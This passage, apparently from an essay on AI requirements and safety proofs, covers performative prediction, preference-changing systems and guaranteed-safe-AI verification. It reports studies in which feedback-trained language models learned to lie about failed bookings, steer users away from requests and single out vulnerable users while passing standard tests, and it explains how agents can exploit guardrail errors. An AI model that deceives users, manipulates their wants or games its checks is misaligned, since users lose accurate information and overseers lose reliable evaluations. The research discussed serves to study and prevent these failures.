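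The engineer can make the function fixed again, almost by definition, by having the response depend on everything the machine has done so far. But no hospital has the same history twice, so nobody can learn such a function by repeating an observation. The engineer must make a simplifying assumption, for instance that only the last month matters, and defend it like any other domain assumption.

The 2026 results on changing responses are correspondingly weaker. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for responses to the whole history compares a sequence of models with the best single model on the data that actually arrived. It does not cover what would have happened if the developer had deployed other models. Hardt proves that, with enough regularisation, the effect of the starting model eventually fades under retraining even if the response keeps changing, but in that case retraining may never settle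 on a single stable model. The shortcut that worked for the coin also fails, because ratios between successive changes no longer measure the strength of the feedback.

The proposal therefore still needs an invariant fact, but now the fact is about how the environment responds to the machine. This change is often worth making. How people react to false alarms is probably steadier than where they stand on a given night. Similarly, Lucas had better reason to trust firms' wish for profit than their past investment. The change helps least when the machine can alter how people react as easily as it can alter what they do.

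### Learners that gain by changing their data

A machine that learns may also use the response function to improve its own score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learners that can change the data they will later receive, and distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour at more than chance rates, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

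In the coin example, there is an incentive to exaggerate, because moving θ from 0.133 to 0.2 lowers the loss. Ordinary retraining does not reveal this incentive, because each round fits θ to the data already collected without accounting for how the next data will change. It therefore stops at 0.133. A learner that tried different values of θ, recorded the loss after each deployment and kept the best value would end up at 0.2. In the radiotherapy example, a similar learner would find that withholding treatment improves its score, even with no concept of a patient.

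It is hard to tell from behaviour whether an incentive is hidden. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the learner is too small, has had too little training or was unlucky. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* therefore uses test environments so simple that a learner able to find the incentivised behaviour almost certainly will. A hospital has no such assurance, so even if its current model has never gained by influencing its own data, a larger model with the same training objective might.

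Some later research, by contrast, uses methods that reveal the incentive on purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues survey methods for finding the performatively optimal model, many of which estimate the distribution map and then choose the model by taking the response into account. This is reasonable when the customer wants the response, as when schools predict which pupils may drop out in order to help them. In other cases it creates a difficulty for the whole proposal, because the response function that an engineer uses to predict how people will react to each specification can also be used by a machine to get the reaction that scores best. The engineer can keep the function out of the machine's training, or add requirements about which reactions are acceptable, which brings back the choice between ensuring a fact and not causing its failure.

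### The feedback-loop rule in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in medicine, education, employment and credit. If such a system continues to learn after it goes on sale or into service, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

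As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for those that are part of products already under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates that apply to a developer depend on whether, and in what form, that proposal became law.

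The rule fits the bank whose interest rates cause the defaults it then learns from, but it fits the radiotherapy model less well. This part of Article 15 covers only systems that continue to learn, and the deaths begin with the model's first version, even if it learns nothing after the hospital installs it. The Act's separate duties on risk management and on monitoring after sale might still cover the case, provided that the monitoring tracks patient survival as well as predictive accuracy.

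## When the machine can change what people want

The hospital with the radiotherapy model could in principle discover its mistake, because it still wanted its patients to live. A machine that talks to people may also change what they want. What a customer wants is a fact about the customer, and if the machine can change it, the requirement is no more secure than the domain assumptions.

### Fixed and tracking requirements

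Suppose the hospital buys a program to plan the ward's night shifts and lets it exchange messages with the ward manager. The hospital could require two nurses on the ward every night, which is the number the manager wants today, or it could require however many the manager wants at the time.

"Two nurses every night" is a fixed requirement, because its author decided once and for all what would satisfy it. "As many nurses as the manager wants" is a tracking requirement, because what satisfies it changes with her wishes. Write w₀ for the number she wanted when the hospital wrote the requirement, wₜ for the number she wants on night t, and xₜ for the number on duty:

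Fixed: xₜ = w₀

Tracking: xₜ = wₜ

On a night with only one nurse, the program can meet the tracking requirement by finding a second nurse or by persuading the manager that one is enough. Persuading her would not meet the fixed requirement, because no message can change w₀, which is in the past.

The wording of a requirement does not always show whether it is fixed or tracking. "Patients rate their care at least four out of five" contains a fixed number, but it is a tracking requirement because what earns a four depends on what patients want when they fill in the form. A fixed requirement does not stop the program from influencing people. To get two nurses onto the ward, the program might persuade someone to want the night shift. That would put two nurses on the ward, whereas persuading the manager would change only the standard.

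Meeting a tracking requirement in this way resembles vacuous satisfaction but is harder to notice. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, argues that stakeholders should be able to tell whether a system has violated a requirement by observing its environment. But a manager whom the program has persuaded can look at the ward, find the number of nurses she wants, and see no violation.

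Ordinary software has many harmless tracking requirements. A thermostat should keep a room at whatever temperature the dial shows. Chopra would call the dial setting an input and reserve "requirement" for the fixed rule that connects the setting to the room. He also describes modal requirements, which have the form "if condition E₀ holds, meet R₀; if E₁ holds, meet R₁". The hospital could write its tracking requirement this way, with a condition for each number of nurses the manager might want. This is safe as long as the machine only detects which condition holds. A machine that can influence the manager may be able to bring about the condition whose requirement is easiest to meet.

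### What a fixed requirement misses

The hospital could avoid this problem by using fixed requirements, but people also change their minds for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing may be the help she asked for, or her health may have improved and the old instruction may no longer make sense. An assistant with a fixed requirement refuses in both cases.

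People's goals are more likely to change the longer a system works for them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that over months, goals shift as people age and as their personalities and circumstances change. In a conventional project, the customer would then ask the engineer for a new requirement. This protects the customer only if the machine has not influenced the request. Otherwise, the new fixed requirement would be based on a wish that the machine produced.

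The philosopher Jon Elster examined a more difficult kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, because they adjust to what is available without the person deciding to adjust them. He argued that these preferences are a problem for any theory that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, since the arrangements may have shaped the wants.

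A tracking requirement is satisfied once the fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, while a fixed requirement still calls for him to get them. The fixed requirement seems better in his case, but it seems worse for a climber who loses the use of her legs and over the years comes to care about music instead. A machine that kept trying to get her up mountains would be serving a wish she no longer has. Donald Bruckner argued in a 2009 paper that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing if the person endorses them on reflection.

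The fox and the climber have both stopped wanting something they cannot have, so any difference between their cases must lie in how they stopped wanting it. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from learning by experience and from deliberately training oneself to want less. Neither form of requirement depends on how the change came about, because a fixed requirement stays the same whenever people change their minds and a tracking requirement always changes with them.

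A machine can also cause people to adapt without persuading them. If the planning program leaves the ward with one nurse for a year, the manager may come to regard one nurse as normal.

### Beliefs, choices and preferences

The fable conflates several changes that call for different remedies. If the fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour but still likes sweet ones, his belief has changed, and tasting one would correct it. If he still wants the grapes but leaves because someone offers him a rabbit, only his choice has changed, and he may come back when the offer ends. If he no longer likes sweet grapes, his preference has changed, and neither tasting one nor ending the offer will restore it.

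Researchers cannot assume that evidence of a change in people's beliefs, intentions or behaviour is also evidence of a change in the other two. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of chatbots that encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, makes this point about earlier research.

In the ward example, a changed belief is the easiest kind of change to deal with. If the program has misled the manager into thinking that the second nurse sleeps through every shift, the hospital can ask what the manager would want if she knew the truth. But if she knows all the facts and now cares more about the budget than about having a second nurse, no correction will restore her earlier preference.

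### A model of people whose wants can change

Carroll and colleagues describe the problem mathematically by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of a machine that acts step by step. In the standard model, the machine takes an action in some state of the world, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person judges the machine's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the state of the world s and the person:

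T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

T gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person. The reward function R_θ depends on θ, so a person can score the same event differently after changing their mind.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them and scores the first showing at −100. That showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later showing at +100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0. The table shows how the total for showing him conspiracy theories at every step depends on which version of Bob does the scoring.

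| Number of steps | Bob as he is at each step | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

If each step is judged by Bob's opinion at the time, the system gains by converting him once it plans three or more steps ahead. If only his final opinion counts, it gains even when it plans one step ahead. No course of action is best by Bob's standards both before and after the conversion. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous. Somebody has to decide whose judgement counts, and they compare eight ways of doing so.

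| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The system converts him | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Nothing | Ignores later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Nothing | Gives no credit for helping people beyond that, and can still reward influence |
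| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Nothing | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Nothing | Can reward quick tricks and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | The designers must decide which version is right |
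| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward is a tracking requirement, and initial reward is a fixed one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

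Initial reward leaves the original Bob alone, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and convert him back if he happened to recover. Retraining the system on his latest wishes might not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

A fixed standard can also lead a system to change a person into someone who rejects that standard. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. By the standard of his initial wishes, an AI assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though once he is a poet he dislikes the life and scores every step at −10.

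Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. In a simple case with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them, a system that plans far enough ahead will provably influence the person if doing so gives a higher long-run average reward than any policy that does not. A system that plans only one step ahead can favor clickbait, which gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would avoid the clickbait but might convert Bob.

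### Taking away the incentive

Designers can try to build a machine that gains nothing by changing what people want, instead of deciding whose wants count. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by identifying the delicate part of the environment. This is anything that deliberate action could easily harm and that is hard to specify a good reward for, such as people's political beliefs.

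A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. To score an action a, the designers calculate the reward the machine would get if it took a but the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action. The machine still observes the actual state of the delicate part, but it earns no reward for changing that state.

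Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. With a path-specific objective, the person's position is treated as delicate, so the agent's reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing therefore earns nothing, and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent responds to the change by taking the short way, though it had no incentive to cause it.

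The program would score each plan against the wishes the ward manager would have developed under some default plan, so persuading her to accept one nurse would not improve its score. The program could still respond if she changed her mind for other reasons.

A machine with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became slightly more interested in whatever the service showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed each user the same topic more often. Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely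 to do harm.

The designers must also know how people's wishes would have developed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot generally establish the effects the method needs. Designers also need a simulation or further assumptions, so the method relies on another response function, one for wishes.

### Language models trained on user feedback

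Experiments can test whether training finds these strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive feedback from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the answers that these users liked and away from those they disliked.

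One of their four settings closely resembles the tracking requirement for the ward. A user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error, so during training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users who no longer wanted to travel had no reason to complain about the failed booking.

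The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Steering is harder for a checker to recognise than a false confirmation, because a question about the weather looks like ordinary advice.

In a therapy-like setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded it for agreeing. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

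These experiments show which behaviors training can produce when feedback rewards them, but they don't measure how often real users would reward them. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, especially when users report a good experience after taking harmful advice. The results also don't show whether the same arguments would change what a real person wants.

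### Persuasion experiments on people

There is much better evidence that language models can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Opinions moved about 12 points more with the most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, than in a control group.

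Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best, with a shift of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These results suggest that much of the effect came from changed beliefs, although agreement with a policy can also reflect a preference. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

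Some of the effect lasts for months, but most of it fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. The models were more persuasive than every group of people, but lost this advantage when the models had to write at human speed and length. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

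The same researchers also let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. This looks more like a change in one decision than a lasting change in how much people want to give.

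In everyday use, opportunities for persuasion are also rarer than in these experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. With one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

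Basic income seldom came up. Forty per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. This is reassuring about covert political campaigns, but less so about a machine that influences what people want from its own task. People already talk to a booking assistant about their bookings, and the ward program discusses staffing with the manager every week. Nobody in the study was using the chatbot for a task that involved the subject it was trying to influence.

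### Evidence of changed preferences

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view without saying that it was trying to persuade them. Among those who completed the follow-up, ratings that it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but only 26 people had such ratings.

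The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The main comparison cannot rule this out as the cause of the shift, because ratings in the control condition started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out. Judgements about how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently, so a shift in one moral judgement did not reliably carry over to another.

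A larger study asked directly what people prefer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5. (People could choose both.)

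The researchers assigned the topics at random. The share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. The content of the conversations seems to matter, not just a month's familiarity with the software. In separate laboratory experiments, a five-minute conversation with an AI about an emotional experience made people more likely to choose AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human.

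*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a related effect from a three-week study of chatbots that flatter their users.

Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing a changed preference, but it could also be learning. In the laboratory experiments, people rated the AI as more supportive after the conversation than they had expected, so they may always have wanted support and found a new source of it. Shi and colleagues also measured what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to. A developer who counted preference for the product as success would get a better score whether people had learned something useful or had become less willing to confide in friends.

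### Whether there is a neutral standard

To separate these cases, an engineer would need a standard of legitimate influence, preferably one that does not depend on the engineer's own opinion of what people should want. ParetoUD, the last of Carroll and colleagues' objectives, is an attempt at one. It permits a policy only if every version of the person that the system could produce considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it chooses one that no other permitted policy improves on for some versions of the person without being worse for others. Under this rule, a tutor could change a pupil's interests if the pupil would approve both before and after the change.

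The rule favors neither a person's earlier self nor their later one, but it gives each a veto. The more ways a system can change someone, the more versions of that person could object. A highly persuasive system might therefore have to do nothing, even when most people would welcome its help.

Another approach is to judge the method of influence instead of the result. A rule could let a machine change people's minds only openly and with accurate information. This would forbid a false booking confirmation and the covert arguments about basic income without ranking anyone's wishes. Someone other than the user would have to enforce the rule, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that people's sense of whether a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. The rule would also need a standard of balance, because the ward program could send the manager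 only true reports and still mislead her by choosing just those that favour one nurse.

Part of the case against a neutral standard comes from changing the story in Bob's example while keeping the numbers. Suppose the machine coaxes him into exercises that he hates at first and later values. The rewards can be the same as before, but many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right objective, so somebody has to make a value judgement. Farquhar and colleagues add that there may be no defensible ranking of people's political views or preferences, and that building one into a machine might be unethical.

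The case against seems stronger if a standard has to settle every situation. Even the rule about openness and accuracy assumes that people should change their minds through good information, but circumstances can change their minds without any information, as with Elster's fox. Still, an engineer doesn't need a complete standard to rule out the clearest abuses. The hospital can forbid the program from making false statements or arguing for weakening a requirement the program has to meet. It can fix the number of nurses for six months at a time and have the manager review it with colleagues who don't get their information from the program. The manager can still change her mind, but the program has fewer ways to influence her.

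## Safety proofs about AI systems that rest on a model of the world

A hospital that uses a program to plan shifts or page nurses might want a proof that the program will not harm patients. The proof would have to connect the program's actions with what happens to patients, so it would need a description of the ward and the people on it. Several AI researchers want developers to supply such proofs for powerful AI systems, and their proposals have the same structure as the satisfaction argument.

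### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals. A system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that, assuming the world model is right, proves that the system meets the safety specification, or at least bounds the probability that it does.

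| In the proposal | In W, S ⊢ R | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| World model | W, the domain assumptions | Indicative |
| Safety specification | R, the requirement | Optative |
| The AI system's policy | The behaviour that S prescribes | Optative while it is a plan |
| Verifier | The check that R follows | None |

The names can mislead, because a safety specification describes effects in the world and is therefore a requirement in Jackson and Zave's sense.

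A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the current state of the world s and an action a:

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state

For example, s might include the number of nurses on the ward, and a might be paging one of them. The set could contain every distribution in which the nurse arrives within two minutes at least 90 per cent of the time.

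Like a distribution map, the world model describes how the ward responds, but it does so one action at a time because the action is an input. The fact that must hold regardless of the machine is now the rule m. This rule depends only on the current state and action, so to represent nurses who are tired of false alarms, the model needs a state variable for past false alarms.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the safety specification. They also advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has covered a million miles safely, but that record may no longer predict the accident rate if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. They recognize the problem, but requiring a model to include people's reactions does not give developers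 a way to predict those reactions.

### A bound with two terms

Write H for harm and W for the statement that the world model is right about everything the proof uses. Harm can happen while the model is right or while it is wrong, and the chance of harm with a wrong model cannot exceed the chance that the model is wrong. Therefore

P(H | π) ≤ P(H and W | π) + P(not W | π)

We call P(H and W | π) the proved term because a proof can limit it. If the verifier shows that the probability of harm is at most 0.001 when the model is right, the proved term is at most 0.001. We call P(not W | π) the assumption term. The proof does not limit this term, even though the term also depends on the policy.

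Suppose a program pages a nurse when a patient's heart seems to have stopped, and harm means that a heart stops within the next 100 nights and no nurse comes in time. In the world model, a paged nurse always arrives within two minutes. Policy A pages after ten seconds of silence from the patient's chest. Policy B pages at the slightest irregularity, about 40 times a night, so it misses fewer emergencies as long as the nurses keep responding.

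| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved term | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Assumption term | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Bound on the chance of harm | 0.011 | 0.2001 |

The bound on harm is 18 times larger for B, because nurses who get 40 pages a night may stop hurrying. A hospital that compares only the certificates would still pick B, because B's proved term is ten times smaller.

A larger bound does not prove that B is more dangerous, since a nurse can ignore a page without anyone dying. If the figures in the table are exact and the same share of the model's failures leads to harm under both policies, B is more dangerous when that share is above about 0.5 per cent.

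In this example, B looks good because the model assigns no penalty to pages, and the program need not gain from the nurses' fatigue. In vacuous satisfaction, the machine benefits from making W false, whereas here the verifier calculates as if W were true, so a policy neither gains nor loses by undermining W. A search through thousands of policies will tend to find those that benefit most from whatever the model leaves out.

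Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar bound in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001 a night, their bound is 0.99 over 100 nights, which matches policy A's assumption term. Matching policy B's term requires an ε of about 0.0022. The footnote uses a single ε and does not connect it to the policy.

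### Models that allow for every response

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically. The model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person rather than a single prediction, and the verifier has to check the safety specification against every behaviour in the set. If the set contains everything nurses might do, however many times they are paged, their reactions cannot make the model false.

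However, nurses might ignore every page, and then no paging policy can guarantee that anyone comes. The hospital could narrow the set of possible behaviors by assuming that each paged nurse comes with a probability of at least one half. If the program pages ten nurses and they decide independently, the chance that none comes is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. But nurses who are tired of the same program will tend to ignore it together, and paging ten at a time will tire them sooner. The program's own paging can therefore make false the assumptions that made the proof useful.

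The usefulness of a nondeterministic model depends on the requirement as well as on how unpredictable people are. Such a model works much better when the requirement does not need anyone's cooperation. Suppose a drug pump must never deliver more than 5 milligrams an hour, and its controller enforces the limit whatever buttons people press. A proof can then cover every sequence of button presses. But if the model allows nurses to forget to refill the pump, no proof can guarantee that a patient gets enough of the drug.

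### Limits on actions, time and operating conditions

A developer can also restrict what the system is able to do, so that it can change fewer facts. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted area. They also describe an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proved statements to a library. People can rely on those statements because their reactions can't make a theorem false. The agent can't run a ward, though, and if it gave the nurses advice instead of theorems, a safety proof would again have to account for their reactions.

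A developer can also limit deployment to a fixed period, after which the system has to pass verification again or shut down safely. If it runs for 10 nights instead of 100, policy A's assumption term falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and B's from 0.2 to about 0.02. Ten such periods bring back the original figures unless somebody checks between them that the nurses still respond. Nurses also remember the earlier periods, so a good result from the first ten nights may not apply to the next ten.

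The developer can also state the conditions in which the system may operate. *From Failure to Alignment* treats a braking failure in extreme fog as a sign that developers need to define those conditions better. A car cannot cause fog, but the way it drives may affect whether a condition such as "other drivers keep a normal distance" holds.

A system's overall accuracy also depends on how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. It scores 94 per cent on a test with nine cats for every dog, 86 per cent with the proportions reversed, and 90.7 per cent with the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany.

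A machine that changes the mix of situations it meets can therefore change its overall failure rate, even if its failure rate in each situation stays the same. Suppose a self-driving car has 1 accident per million kilometres among patient drivers and 10 among aggressive ones. If its presence raises the share of aggressive drivers from 10 to 50 per cent, its overall rate rises from 1.9 to 5.5. With Wiesbrock's method, the developer would write down the expected proportions and could at least compare them with the traffic on the road.

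Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making such comparisons while the system runs, and switching to a backup if observations contradict the world model. The backup must be able to reach a safe state, since nobody can simply turn off a car's controller on a motorway. Monitoring suits policy B fairly well, because 40 pages a night would soon show that nurses were arriving late. It helps less with a change whose effects appear only in an emergency, such as a manager cutting a post because the alarms are reliable.

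### Putting a number on the assumption term

The hospital could demand a limit on the assumption term for every policy and compare the totals, and it would then pick policy A. But the limit is hard to establish. If the nurses respond every night in a 300-night trial, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of their failing to respond is below 1 per cent a night, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.0001, the figure for policy A, would take about 30,000 nights, or 300 nights in each of 100 wards. The calculation assumes that the nights are alike and independent, and a different policy would need its own trial.

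Evidence about people will therefore usually be much weaker than a proof. If a hospital can show only that the assumption term is below 0.01, reducing the proved term from 0.001 to 0.0001 hardly changes the total.

A better approach may be to find one limit on the assumption term for a whole class of policies. Suppose the hospital has good evidence that the term stays below 0.01 for every policy that sends at most five pages a night. It can then let the program choose the policy in that class with the best certificate, because no choice within the class would push the term above 0.01. A single ε would be justified in the same way. The hospital still relies on a fact about nurses, but "nurses tolerate five pages a night" is easier to test than "nurses always come". The trial would have to include the most annoying policies that the class allows.

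Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest giving the verifier several world models, each with a probability. If the hospital assigns a 20 per cent probability to a model in which frequent pages tire the nurses, policy B no longer gets the better certificate. This approach works for reactions that somebody has thought of or that a learning program can infer from data.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher who worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed getting the probabilities from an AI system that does not try to achieve anything. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain data and estimate probabilities. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is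 too high. Its estimate could cover P(H | π) as a whole, including reactions that nobody wrote into a model by hand.

The predictions can affect people, so the 2025 paper offers two safeguards. The predictor can make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. A second copy of the predictor can also check whether releasing a prediction would influence the world unacceptably, for example by swaying an election, and withhold it if so.

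In the imagined world, a prediction cannot affect whether it comes true, so the predictor gains nothing by trying to influence events. But if people act on the prediction, it may be wrong about the real world, like an election poll that ignores how voters will react to it. This safeguard can therefore give an engineer the wrong facts.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that can forecast the effects of its own outputs but is never rewarded for those effects. It is trained on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after deployment feeds back into training. Most of the data takes the form "this person claimed x on this date" instead of "x", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say without imitating them.

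Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares the risk of harm from releasing it with the risk from giving no answer, a baseline like those in do-not-cause requirements. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, raising the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent makes the odds about ten times higher and increases their natural logarithm by about 2.3.

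A predictor that takes account of its own effects may find several answers that would each come true if published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor scored on what happens could choose whichever of these suits it, and proposes reporting a set of values instead. The paper proves that this set always exists, is never empty, and reduces to the usual single estimate if the prediction has no effect. Somebody who needs one number would still have to choose it themselves instead of leaving the choice to the predictor.

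*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) addresses a different risk, that a predictor will push the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict, as the optimal model did with the coin. It proposes making predictors compete for a fixed total score. Making the world more predictable helps all of them, so none gains an advantage over the others by doing so.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also includes a theorem that, under the paper's assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Predictors that do this are rare among all possible ones, and training does not directly push towards them. The design is still incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues state what the data-labelling step must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

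The theorem measures danger by the best inference from the available data, which may be wrong. For example, if the data contains nothing about tired nurses, an honest predictor may underestimate the risk of policy B. The paper excludes honest mistakes of this kind and deliberate misuse from its scope.

A guardrail's accidental mistakes matter more when an AI agent searches for a plan that the guardrail will accept. The agent needs only one mistake, so the mistakes do not have to be coordinated. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a thousand, independently each time, an agent that tries 3,000 harmful plans has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The agent would select for the guardrail's errors, much as the hospital selected policy B. Using a predictor without goals removes one reason for the estimate of harm to be wrong, but it does not make the estimate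 safe to optimise against.

### Whether anyone can model people and institutions

Critics doubt that anyone can describe people's responses well enough for a proof. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most serious AI threats all eventually involve complex surroundings, including human bodies and minds. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects someone would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

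Dickson finds misinformation harder still. A chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or in an email to anyone in the world, so the people building the world model would not know whose minds to include. The safety specification is also hard to write, because true statements can mislead when taken out of context.

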